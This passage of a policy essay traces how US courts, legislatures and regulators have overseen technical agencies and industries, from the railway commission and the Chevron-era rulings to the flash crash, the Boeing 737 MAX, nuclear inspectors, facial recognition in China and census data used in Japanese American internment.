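4. Courts and legislatures therefore check the procedure, such as whether the agency kept a record, gave reasons and heard objections.
5. The procedures pile up until they are hard to understand too.

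Suppose a commission fixes the freight rate for wheat at 40 cents a hundredweight, and the railway says it needs 50. The same track also carries cattle and passengers, so accountants can argue endlessly about how much of its cost belongs to the wheat. A judge cannot settle that argument, but he can check that the railway got a hearing and that the commission's file contains evidence for 40 cents. If so, he will probably uphold the rate, even if the right figure was 46.

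### The railway commission

In August 1871 a speeding locomotive hit a stationary train at Revere, near Boston, killing 29 passengers. The company was liable for negligence, but investigators found that it had broken no law. American railways grew from 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 166,000 in 1890, and state commissions could not control rates on interstate traffic. In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate those rates. Its five commissioners had fixed terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

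The Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that Congress had not clearly given the Interstate Commerce Commission the power to set rates, which left the commission to collect data. Congress granted the power in laws of 1906 and 1910. Courts then began to leave technical analysis to the commission and decide questions of law themselves. They checked its record for sufficient evidence and fair procedure but did not judge whether its conclusions were wise. The commission had to hold hearings and disclose its evidence, and it could make railways keep uniform accounts. Caputo finds the same three methods of oversight in every later period: dividing authority, reviewing the record and forcing disclosure.

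### Rules for every agency

The Depression led to more than 20 new agencies in 1933 and 1934. The Social Security Administration used punched cards to register 26 million workers in its first four months. Another agency set crop quotas from statistical surveys, so a farmer who thought his quota was unfair had to dispute figures for the whole sector.

Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946, and it still governs nearly all federal agencies. To make a rule, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments from anyone and explain its final version. People harmed by the rule can usually ask a court to review it. These procedures give a farmer a way to challenge a rule based on crop statistics, though they don't make the statistics easier to understand.

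From the 1960s, Congress asked agencies harder scientific questions, such as what concentration of lead endangers public health. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used computer models of how pollution spreads, which opponents could audit but few judges could follow. *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court case, concerned the meaning of "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The EPA wanted to let a company treat a whole factory as one source, so that the company could offset new emissions in one building with cuts in another. During the deliberations, Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly said that when he got confused, he went with the agency. The Court held that if Congress had not directly settled a question, judges should accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency.

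In the same period, judges examined agencies' reasoning more closely. They asked whether an agency had considered every relevant factor and reasonable alternative, and whether it had explained its changes of policy. A court could therefore accept an agency's reading of the law and still strike down its rule because the agency had not answered an objection.

### One number, 700,000 comments

Caputo's main example of the burden this oversight creates is the EPA's 2024 revision of its air-quality standard for fine particles, which are small enough to get deep into the lungs. The revision took three years and changed one number. The EPA had to process 700,000 comments, which would take one person more than eleven working years to read at two minutes each. Its introduction to the rule was 200 pages long, although the Administrative Procedure Act requires only a "concise general statement" of a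 rule's basis and purpose.

In practice, agencies do not give all comments equal attention. Even when an advocacy campaign sends a million identical messages, the agency's lawyers concentrate on detailed submissions from companies that may sue, because these preview the arguments they will face in court. Caputo contrasts the construction company that will litigate with the asthmatic children who will breathe the air. Congress also depends on organised groups to tell it when an agency has gone wrong. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called this "fire-alarm" oversight in 1984. It saves legislators from monitoring agencies themselves, but the groups best able to raise the alarm are those that can afford to watch an agency constantly.

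We can't tell from one rule how much of the three years was due to procedure. Reviewing the medical evidence takes time under any procedure, and a limit that applies to the whole country probably deserves some debate. Procedure also catches mistakes. Robodebt might well have failed at the proposal stage if Australian officials had been required to publish their method and answer objections, since anyone with an irregular income could have pointed out the flaw.

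### Three rulings in two years

Between 2024 and 2026 the Supreme Court changed much of this arrangement. *Loper Bright* (2024) overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. An agency can still try to persuade them with its experience, but it no longer wins just because its interpretation is reasonable. The ruling reduces the legal weight of agencies' expertise but does not affect their independence from the president. Caputo objects that moving a technical question to a court does not make it less technical.

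*Jarkesy* (2024) gave defendants the right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, seeks civil penalties. The commission could previously bring such cases before its own specialised judges. Defendants now get a court independent of their accuser, but the commission has to take these cases to courts that already have backlogs.

The third case began in March 2025, when President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and protects consumers, without alleging misconduct. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the president may remove FTC commissioners at will. The ruling overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the commissioners' protection from removal.

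The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, but the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar agencies at will too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Federal Reserve is an exception. The Court ruled the same day that the administration had wrongly denied a Fed governor the chance to argue her case before Trump fired her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

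Chief Justice Roberts argued that when officials answer to the president and power is exercised badly, the people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". Presidential control improves what Caputo calls responsibility scrutability, since voters can hold one person responsible, but it does little to help them follow the decisions themselves. Each voter has one vote every four years to judge the president's handling of toy safety, broadcasting licences, company mergers and everything else.

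Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about the power the president had gained. Congress gave these agencies authority to write rules and judge disputes as well as enforce the law, and the president now controls all three functions. A company out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, only to face a new rule from another and a prosecution from a third.

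It is less clear how much expertise the ruling puts at risk, because commissioners were often not neutral experts. William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, was a former congressman who, in Gorsuch's account, owed his post mainly to party loyalty and perhaps to his links with the timber industry. Most of an agency's technical knowledge belongs to its staff. A separate 2026 regulation threatens them more directly by moving tens of thousands more civil service posts into a category without the usual protection from dismissal. The two changes may reinforce each other. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, recalled early American warnings that officials who can be fired at will become compliant, and a compliant agency head has less reason to keep a scientist whose results are unwelcome.

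The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still respond by taking powers back from agencies, that the Senate could refuse to confirm nominees, or that new laws could require a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority vote, before a commission acts. But Gorsuch expects presidents to veto any law that reduces their new power, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A minimum could also backfire. The FTC had two commissioners left when the Court ruled, so a rule requiring three of its five members to be present would have stopped it from acting.

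### Do judges want government they can understand?

Caputo sees these rulings as a single project to cut administration, which had become too complicated for judges to follow, back to a size that judges, and the public through the president, can oversee. He thinks the Court is broadly right about the problem, but that its solution is harmful because it restores some accountability by making government less capable.

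Politics is the obvious rival explanation. Republican presidents appointed all six justices in the *Slaughter* majority, and Democratic presidents appointed the three dissenters. Caputo replies that a court simply hostile to agencies would not have deferred to them in two 2025 cases. In one, the Court told judges to accept agencies' choices about how far an environmental review should extend. In the other, it declined to revive an old doctrine limiting how much power Congress may delegate. The environmental case is weak evidence, since a court that merely favoured developers would have ruled the same way. The delegation case is stronger evidence, because the justices passed up a chance to weaken agencies across the board.

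Two other facts fit his account badly. First, he attributes to judges' confusion both the Court's decision to defer to agencies in 1984 and its decision to stop in 2024, when the science had become no easier. Confusion therefore explains little unless something else, such as the justices' views about regulation, decides which result follows. Caputo acknowledges that the politics of deregulation also shaped *Chevron*. Second, the Federal Reserve kept its protection, though few voters could explain how it sets interest rates. The Court reasoned that the Federal Reserve follows in the tradition of the early national banks, which presidents did not fully control.

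The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026) argues that the majority dismissed evidence that early Congresses thought agencies could decide some matters independently of the president. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the justices had been weakening the 1935 precedent for years, and Roberts called it a "dried husk" at the hearing in December. A legal campaign that long is hard to attribute to judges' recent difficulties with complicated agencies.

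### Officials before the railways

The legal scholar Mashaw (2010) shows in *The American Model of Federal Administrative Law* that Congress gave officials broad discretion from the beginning, long before 1887, when Caputo starts his history. A 1789 law provided military pensions under whatever regulations the president chose. During the trade embargo of 1807 to 1809, customs officers could seize a ship if they thought there was an intent to evade the law.

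Courts then generally refused to review a decision if the statute gave the official any discretion. But a shipowner could sue the customs officer personally for damages, and the officer's only defence was that he had acted correctly. Local juries decided these suits, and in Massachusetts they were unwilling to enforce the embargo. Treasury Secretary Albert Gallatin warned President Jefferson that collectors would not "risk all they are worth in doubtful cases".

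Before the early twentieth century, judges rarely examined the substance of pension or land decisions. When they began to review agencies' records, they were therefore watching many officials more closely than before, which complicates the idea that courts retreated from substance to procedure. Juries did examine the substance of some decisions, and this could frighten officials out of enforcing the law.

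Congress was no better equipped. It had almost no staff, and departments often drafted their own statutes. When it wanted to improve the law on steamboat boiler explosions in the 1840s, it asked the Commissioner of Patents, one of its few scientific officers. An 1852 law required steamboat inspectors to have suitable training and experience. That supports Caputo's claim that new technologies bring in experts, though it happened a generation before the railway commission.

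Agencies did much of the day-to-day supervision themselves. They wrote manuals, published their decisions as precedents, separated prosecutors from the people who decided cases, and sent out inspectors. The Land Office set up an appeals board in 1881. Mashaw argues that these internal rules still shape officials' behaviour more than the courts do. If so, a history built on Supreme Court cases, as Caputo's largely is, leaves out the most effective form of supervision.

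Caputo answers that the early agencies were much narrower than modern ones, and that today's legal doctrine grew out of the disputes over the 1887 commission. Law & Liberty's *Mashaw on the Administrative State* also endorses the objection that a few early agencies with some modern powers do not amount to an administrative state. Both points are fair, but the causes of the administrative state matter more than its starting date. Pensions came from wars and land claims from westward expansion, so technology was only one reason Congress relied on officials. Caputo accepts that farmers' campaigns and party politics helped create the agencies he describes, and says he is identifying a pattern rather than giving a full explanation.

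Legal Planet's *Revisiting the Origin of the Administrative State* (2012) draws a gloomier lesson from Mashaw's work, that the conflict between expert administration and democratic control may be inherent in democratic government. If so, better tools, including the AI systems Caputo places his hopes in, might ease the conflict but would not end it.

### Judges who understood the rule

The American pattern also comes partly from foreign ideas. In 1887, the year Congress created the railway commission, the future president Woodrow Wilson published an essay on administration. Gorsuch describes how Wilson and like-minded scholars admired the Prussian bureaucracy and wanted American experts to have similar freedom from popular control. Prussia was a monarchy, which may be one reason its model has always fitted awkwardly with American elections.

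The Dutch childcare benefits scandal suggests that judges can fail to check agencies even when they understand the subject. Dutch administrative courts decide for themselves what benefit laws mean, much as *Loper Bright* now requires American judges to do. The judges in the scandal were specialists, and the repayment rule involved no difficult science, but they still interpreted the law too harshly for years.

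## What happens when the regulated understand the technology better than the regulator?

The Dutch judges could read the repayment rule they applied so harshly. Regulators of technical industries often have more trouble understanding what they oversee, because the companies they supervise designed the equipment, run it every day and keep most of the records. How far this weakens a regulator depends on who holds the technical records, who can read them and who does the checking. The United States has arranged this differently for share trading, aircraft and nuclear power.

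### Five months to explain half an hour

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about thirty minutes. At about 2:40 pm the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, fell 5 per cent in five minutes. While it recovered, hundreds of individual shares and funds plunged, some to a penny.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the shares. Their preliminary report came out in twelve days but explained almost nothing. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman 2010), a speech by one of the SEC's investigators, describes the delay. E-Mini futures trade on a single market, so the CFTC had its data within weeks. Shares trade on many exchanges and private venues, each with its own formats and databases, and a dedicated SEC team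 needed three months to get the records into one database. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the final report appeared on 30 September, 147 days after the crash.

According to the investigators, buyers had been withdrawing from the E-Mini all day. Offers to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40. At 2:32 one firm's program had begun selling 75,000 contracts, with no limit on price or time. Other firms' programs reacted, and within a few minutes offers to buy only about 1,000 contracts remained. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares then stopped trading, either because they had hit their own risk limits or suspected that the prices on their screens were wrong. Procter & Gamble's share price fell 36 per cent. Berman (2011) recalled in *Market Structure* that the exchanges and the industry's own regulator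 later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The trading firms knew far more than the SEC about their own systems, but they did not understand the crash either. In interviews that summer, traders told SEC staff they had not known what was going on. Most firms could see only the parts of the market where they traded. Only a regulator could demand everybody's records, so after three months of collecting data, the SEC was in some ways better placed than the firms to understand the crash.

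The 2010 report on the crash used minute-by-minute figures for a market that moved in milliseconds. It also did not mention a London trader whom US prosecutors charged in 2015 with placing large orders that day which he never meant to carry out. Researchers who later studied the data doubted that he caused the crash, but his part in that day's trading took almost five years to become public.

### Buying a view of the market

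In 2012 the SEC bought the Market Information Data Analytics System (MIDAS), which collects prices and orders from the exchanges' own data feeds and from the public record of trades. It took in about a billion records a day, according to JD Supra. The public record alone was inadequate because at the time it left out most trades of fewer than 100 shares.

The supplier was Tradeworx, a high-frequency trading firm, and WatersTechnology's *Regulators Take Aim at Market Malfeasance with Industry-Supplied Surveillance System* notes that the choice drew attention because the SEC regulates such firms. The conflict of interest was real but probably not very dangerous, because exchanges sell the same feeds to other customers and the SEC could have caught a doctored copy by comparing it with someone else's. In 2019 the contract went to MayStreet, a market-data company, according to Markets Media's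 *MayStreet to Provide Data for MIDAS* (2019).

More importantly, MIDAS does not show which orders came from the same customer. Suppose an investor asks a broker to sell 1,000 shares, and the broker sends 600 to one exchange and 400 to another, then cancels the 400. The feeds would show two apparently unrelated orders and a cancellation. Manipulators often place orders and then cancel them, so an investigator who cannot link the orders may see nothing wrong.

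### Why the exchanges run the audit trail

The SEC's remedy was the consolidated audit trail, a database meant to track every order in US shares and options from the customer's broker to execution or cancellation. Each firm gives every step an identifier, and the database links the steps into one history. SEC staff had largely prepared the proposal before the flash crash, one of them told Markets Media, but the crash made the case for it much stronger.

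In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, to build the system together. American law makes these bodies police their own members, so they needed the data too. They had also run the earlier audit trails, two of which they created under settlements with the SEC in 1996 and 2000. SEC staff had to request data from those trails each time they wanted it, but they have direct access to the new system. The exchanges and FINRA own it jointly, and a FINRA subsidiary operates it for them under contract.

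The SEC approved the plan for the consolidated audit trail in 2016, but the system's owners declared it complete only in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) reports that the SEC had expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. After cuts, the 2026 budget was about $156 million.

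SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the costs had "ballooned beyond belief", but the system received 154 trillion records in 2024, while the plan had assumed 14.6 trillion a year. If those counts are comparable, the actual cost was about $1.60 per million records, compared with an expected cost of about $3.80.

The governance is harder to defend. Each exchange has one vote, and several companies own more than one exchange. FINRA complains that four groups control 21 of the 27 votes, while even the most important decisions need only two-thirds (18 votes). Brokers must pay much of the bill but have no vote.

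The system is still in court over that bill. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding rules but left the database running, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The court found that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass their share on to brokers. The SEC's replacement rules, described in FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, split the cost of each trade evenly among the exchange or FINRA, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, which comes to roughly $52 million each on the 2026 budget. The owners may not bill brokers after March 2028. A trade association and the trading firm Citadel Securities have challenged this arrangement too.

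On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail. Exchanges and brokers would report directly to the SEC "or its designee", and Congress would pay, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026). Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that Nasdaq, Citadel and FINRA had all supported public funding, and that comments are due by 25 January 2027. The industry has an obvious reason to like the plan, which would move its costs to taxpayers. The SEC would gain control of its main source of evidence, but its ability to monitor the market would then depend on each year's budget, and it might still hire FINRA's subsidiary to run the database.

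For privacy reasons, the SEC has already dropped the requirement that the database hold customers' names and addresses. Investigators can still see one anonymous customer's trades across several brokers, but they must ask the brokers who the customer is.

The SEC can observe much more than it could in 2010. It holds or can get the records, and it has hired people who can read them, including Berman, who joined after almost twenty years in finance.

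### Certifying your own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new airliner, but it delegates much of the work to manufacturers' employees, as the law has long allowed. For decades the FAA picked individual engineers at the manufacturers, who reported to it on whether a part met the rules. In 2005 it introduced a system, extended to Boeing in 2009, in which it authorised a unit inside a manufacturer, and the company chose and managed the unit's members. At the time of the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500.

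The FAA has good reasons to delegate some certification work to manufacturers. A new airliner requires thousands of routine findings, such as whether a seat frame bears the required load, and the engineers who designed the aircraft know it best. The manufacturer submits plans for showing that each part complies, and the FAA decides which to review itself. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

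The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pitching up too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Faulty sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

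The official inquiries agreed that the FAA had not understood MCAS, but they found different reasons. The House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that, in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and found the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the test, but nobody told the agency. In a 2016 survey of employees with this authority, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure from the company.

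The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA test pilots knew Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but the FAA engineers responsible for certification and the officials deciding how much training airline pilots needed did not. Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing the change. The company later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the training officials about MCAS, though a jury acquitted the only one whom prosecutors charged.

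Ignorance explains only part of the FAA's handling of the 737 MAX. After the first crash, the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix the plane could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came three months after the estimate.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf. Manufacturers must disclose new, safety-critical features, and the FAA must review them before delegating their approval. The law also protects these employees' right to contact FAA staff directly and forbids companies from interfering with their work. In late 2019, the FAA had already stopped letting Boeing certify each finished MAX as fit to fly.

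These reforms mostly concerned design, but the next failure was in manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight over Oregon because Boeing workers had not reinstalled four bolts. Investigators could not find out who had removed them, because nobody had recorded the removal as required. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and found the FAA's surveillance ineffective. The FAA capped Boeing's output, then relaxed its oversight in autumn 2025, when it allowed the company to sign off on some of its own aircraft again.

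### Inspectors with a desk at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also relies on plant operators for most of its information, but since the late 1970s it has posted its own staff at the plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 it extended the practice to every operating site, usually with at least two resident inspectors at each. Proposals to place evaluators inside AI companies have a similar aim.

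Under the commission's rules, the company running the plant has to give the inspectors an office and let them go wherever regular employees can go. Its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors watch the control room, observe tests, and read the operators' logs and the plant's list of known faults. Somebody outside the company can therefore compare its records with the machinery. If a log lists a backup pump as ready, for example, an inspector can walk over and look at it.

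Nuclear inspectors can check only a sample, and they cannot reach some parts of a plant while it is running. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of metal, leaving a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. NRC inspectors knew of some warning signs, including rust that kept clogging filters in the reactor building, but did not realise what they meant. Congress's auditors found that the NRC had inspected less and asked fewer questions because it regarded the operator as a good performer.

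Inspectors can also miss what people hide from them. In 2007 a guard at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania filmed colleagues asleep on duty. The commission had received a warning months earlier and passed it to the plant's operator, which investigated and said it could not confirm the claim. The resident inspectors had the right to walk in on the guards at any time, but the commission had left the checking to the operator.

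An inspector who spends years at one plant may start to see things as its managers do. The NRC has therefore limited postings to seven years. Inspectors may not own shares in the companies they regulate, and they spend time at other plants for comparison. Regional office staff visit, bring in specialists and help judge how serious a finding is.

These measures protect the inspector's independence, but not that of the officials above her. In autumn 2001 NRC staff, worried about cracks at plants like Davis-Besse, drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down by the end of the year. The commission let it run until mid-February instead. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the company the cost had strongly influenced the decision. The rules may not last, since an executive order of May 2025 told the commission to rewrite its regulations and make its oversight of reactors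 less burdensome.

### Work that someone can check

Despite the FAA's difficulties, a regulator can let a company check its own work without becoming weaker, provided the regulator can redo some of the checks. Suppose a manufacturer's employees sign 1,000 findings, and 5 per cent are wrong. A regulator that repeats 50 of them at random has about a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one mistake. Even a small agency can do that, and employees who know their findings may be checked have a reason to be careful.

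Random checks are much worse at finding a single dangerous error. If only one of the 1,000 findings is wrong, the same 50 checks have a 5 per cent chance of including it. The regulator has to know which findings matter, and the company knows more about that than the regulator does. The FAA, for example, could have reviewed MCAS closely, but its engineers needed to know that Boeing had made it more powerful, and they depended on Boeing to tell them. An agency that delegates nearly everything may also lose the people who would know what to ask, much as the Census Bureau did when it gave up building its own scanners.

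By this test, the FAA had become partly hollow by 2016, at least for flight-control software, although it kept every legal power it needed. The SEC, by contrast, had never been able to check a market as fast as the one it oversaw in 2010. The NRC kept its ability to check, and its worst mistakes came from not using it.

The comparison has limits. The flash crash and the MAX are famous because they were failures, and both were investigated by inquiries with the power to demand documents. Nobody has investigated the thousands of delegated findings that were correct. From February 2009 to January 2025, US passenger airlines had no crash that killed more than one person on board, and delegation was routine throughout. Reactors are also easier to watch than markets, since the US has fewer than a hundred and most have been running for decades.

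The nuclear failures became known in the same way, while an inspector's successes rarely make the news. In 2009 NRC inspectors examined the flood defences at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska, where the operator planned to stack sandbags on top of steel floodgates. The inspectors concluded that the gates were too narrow to hold the sandbags. The operator disputed this for months, lost the argument and improved its defences. In June 2011 the Missouri River rose and surrounded the plant.

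## Does information technology favour rulers over those who check them?

The inspectors who argued with the operator of Fort Calhoun had a strong state behind them. But a state strong enough to overrule a power company can also mistreat its citizens, who need some way to stop it. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty depends on both a strong state and a strong society. They call a state too weak to keep order or protect people's rights an "absent Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. If society is too weak to restrain it, the state becomes a "despotic Leviathan".

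The corridor between the two is narrow because the state and society both keep trying to gain power, and a new technology can help one more than the other. Factories, for example, brought workers together, which made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. In the early twentieth century, democratic governments responded with social insurance and formal collective bargaining.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies the corridor idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at every kind of decision. It describes a path out of the corridor on each side.

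AI could lead to a despotic state by making surveillance so cheap that a government can punish every breach of every rule. Many laws are tolerable only because officials enforce them loosely. In 2022, Tesla had to recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Police let most human drivers off, partly because they cannot watch every junction, but a regulator can see what every copy of a program does. AI could also concentrate power inside the government, because a few people in charge of an automated agency could direct work that once needed the cooperation of thousands of officials.

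An absent state could emerge if AI spreads faster among citizens and companies than among officials. People could use it to hide money in complicated financial structures or invent false identities, hostile groups could use it to manipulate elections or organise insurgencies, and billions of AI agents acting for their users could generate more activity than any government can follow. States already depend on companies for some information. After a mass shooting in California in 2015, Apple refused to help the FBI open an attacker's iPhone, and the FBI eventually paid an Australian firm to do it (Carugati, Loyle and Steinberg, *The Sensitive Politics Of Information For Digital States*).

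Bullock and colleagues expect AI to act through three channels: how agencies decide cases, how they organise themselves, and how citizens tell the government what they want. Each could help or harm liberty. For example, a personal AI might represent a citizen's views on hundreds of decisions she has no time to study, but anyone who tampered with it could misrepresent her on those same decisions. Bullock and colleagues don't estimate whether help or harm is more likely, and most of their argument concerns systems more capable than any they could observe.

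### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides direct evidence on whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government prevent unrest. It uses reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, taken from a worldwide news database. It also uses 28,023 contracts, found in a search of about 3 million government purchasing contracts, in which police and other security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies.

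Local police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. A prefecture (the level of government below a province) that had one standard deviation more unrest in one quarter bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of it in the next. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest. Places with more unrest buy more facial recognition, so a simple comparison might suggest that the cameras cause protests. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people turn out and which officials cannot control. They predicted each prefecture's unrest from its local weather and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. Then they checked whether the prediction held equally well where the police had more facial recognition.

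In prefectures where police had an average amount of the technology, a one-standard-deviation rise in the unrest predicted from the weather went with a rise of about 0.92 standard deviations in actual unrest. Where police had one standard deviation more of the technology, the rise was only about 0.69, a quarter less. The effect of the weather fell by at least half where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras, though cameras alone made no clear difference.

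The main weakness is that facial recognition purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so prefectures that bought more might have been better run or more repressive in other ways. As a check, the economists looked at AI purchases by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks, and found no significant effect on unrest. Past unrest and local leaders' chances of promotion did not explain the result either. The estimate is imprecise. In the simplest version, the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to one about twice the estimate. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

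They also found that police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and that more of the recruits worked at desks. A government that needs fewer officers on the street may have less to fear from officers who sympathise with protesters. Companies that won a contract to supply it after local unrest produced about 49 per cent more software within two years, much of it for commercial customers, so spending on repression helped the industry that supplies it to grow.

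But the tool may also have weakened a check on local officials. Some scholars argue that news of local unrest helps the central government learn what its distant officials are doing. If so, a prefecture that uses facial recognition to prevent a protest about a corrupt land sale may also prevent Beijing from hearing of the sale, though the study did not test this.

Digital tools have also helped protesters. Beraja and colleagues cite research finding that social media supported protest movements and populist parties in a range of countries. Rulers can sometimes cut off access to these tools. When Egyptians used the internet to organise against President Hosni Mubarak, his government shut it down, though it had to rely on private internet companies to do so. Facial recognition is harder for protesters to use because it works best with a government's cameras and identity records.

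### The census and the internment of Japanese Americans

A democracy can also use its records against its citizens, including records that people supplied for a harmless purpose. In 1910 President Taft announced that the US census had nothing to do with taxes, the army or law enforcement, and that nobody could "be harmed in any way" by answering it. During the First World War, officials used the answers to prosecute men who had not registered for military service. They argued that Taft's proclamation did not have the force of law (Anderson and Seltzer 2009, *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*).

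In 1929 Congress wrote the Census Bureau's promise of confidentiality into law. The law barred the Bureau from showing individual answers to outsiders, and barred anyone from using them to a person's detriment. It worked for a decade, and the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, complained that the Bureau kept refusing the FBI's requests. In late 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence drafted a bill to open the records. The Bureau's director, William Austin, opposed it, and the Roosevelt administration dropped it, partly because it feared that people would stop answering the 1940 census.

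After the 1940 election, the administration forced Austin to retire. His successor, J. C. Capt, began working for the change within days. Anderson and Seltzer's *Discussion* traces his efforts through a bill that stalled in the House and a failed attempt to get a presidential order, until he had the provision added to the Second War Powers Act of March 1942. The Act let the Commerce Department, which ran the census, give any of its records to any agency for use in the war. Austin could resist the change only while he held his job, which matters now that US presidents can dismiss the heads of many agencies at will.

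The Census Bureau gave the Army counts of Japanese Americans by small area, in some places down to the city block. The confidentiality law did not forbid sharing these counts because they identified nobody, but they showed soldiers which blocks to search when the Army forced Japanese Americans on the West Coast from their homes. Anderson and Seltzer call such figures "meso data" because they fall between national totals and individual records and can still be used to target a group.

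The Bureau also released names. In August 1943, the Secret Service asked for a list of Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C., while it investigated reported threats against the president (Los Angeles Times, 2007). Census officials supplied the information in seven days, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. Seltzer thinks such speed suggests the procedure was routine. That is plausible, but the documents concern Washington and do not show that the Army had names from the Bureau when it removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

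The Census Bureau's skill at counting people made the injustice of interning Japanese Americans easier to carry out, but the census did not cause it. A federal commission later blamed racial prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership, and even J. Edgar Hoover had thought the case for mass evacuation had not been made. The Army could probably have found most of the families without the Bureau, though more slowly.

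The wartime provision lapsed in 1947, and Anderson writes that Congress removed most of the remaining authority to release individual answers in 1976. The rules on small-area counts changed less. In 2000 the Bureau apologised for its part in the internment, according to History News Network's *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' individual data*. In 2003 it gave the Department of Homeland Security counts of Arab Americans by postal code. The department said it needed the counts to choose languages for airport signs, which Anderson and Seltzer call "patently absurd".

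### Why a democracy might need some opacity

The officials who feared for the 1940 census argued that a government that breaks its privacy promises may end up knowing less. Alston and Carugati turn this into a general theory in *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*. Opacity is their term for how much of people's lives the state in practice cannot see, whether because of the law, the available technology or people's own precautions. A government needs to see enough to collect taxes and catch criminals, but it also needs people's trust and cooperation. People who expect to be watched censor themselves and withdraw from public life. Alston and Carugati argue that, beyond some point, seeing more makes a democratic state less capable.

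They also argue that people's opacity to the state tends to shrink even when nobody has decided that it should. Agencies adopt new tools quickly, while courts and legislatures respond years later. Congress expanded surveillance powers in October 2001, and by 2006 officials were using them to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public found out in 2013, and Congress ended the practice in 2015, but the new law applied to future collection and left existing records in place. Data also spread between agencies. A lawsuit in Oregon alleges that the state police let federal immigration officers search state databases for years, despite a state law meant to limit such cooperation.

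A court's mistakes can expand state surveillance even when the court has no bias. Suppose a court gets ten surveillance cases slightly wrong, five in favour of privacy and five in favour of the police. If the police find new tools to get round the five strict rulings, while the data gathered under the five lenient ones stay on file, the state ends up seeing more than it should. Alston and Carugati call this a ratchet and think it becomes a constitutional problem when new tools arrive faster than courts can respond. For example, a company founded in 2017 has placed about 90,000 number-plate readers in roughly 6,000 American towns and cities, while the first comprehensive state law on such readers took effect in Oregon in March 2026.

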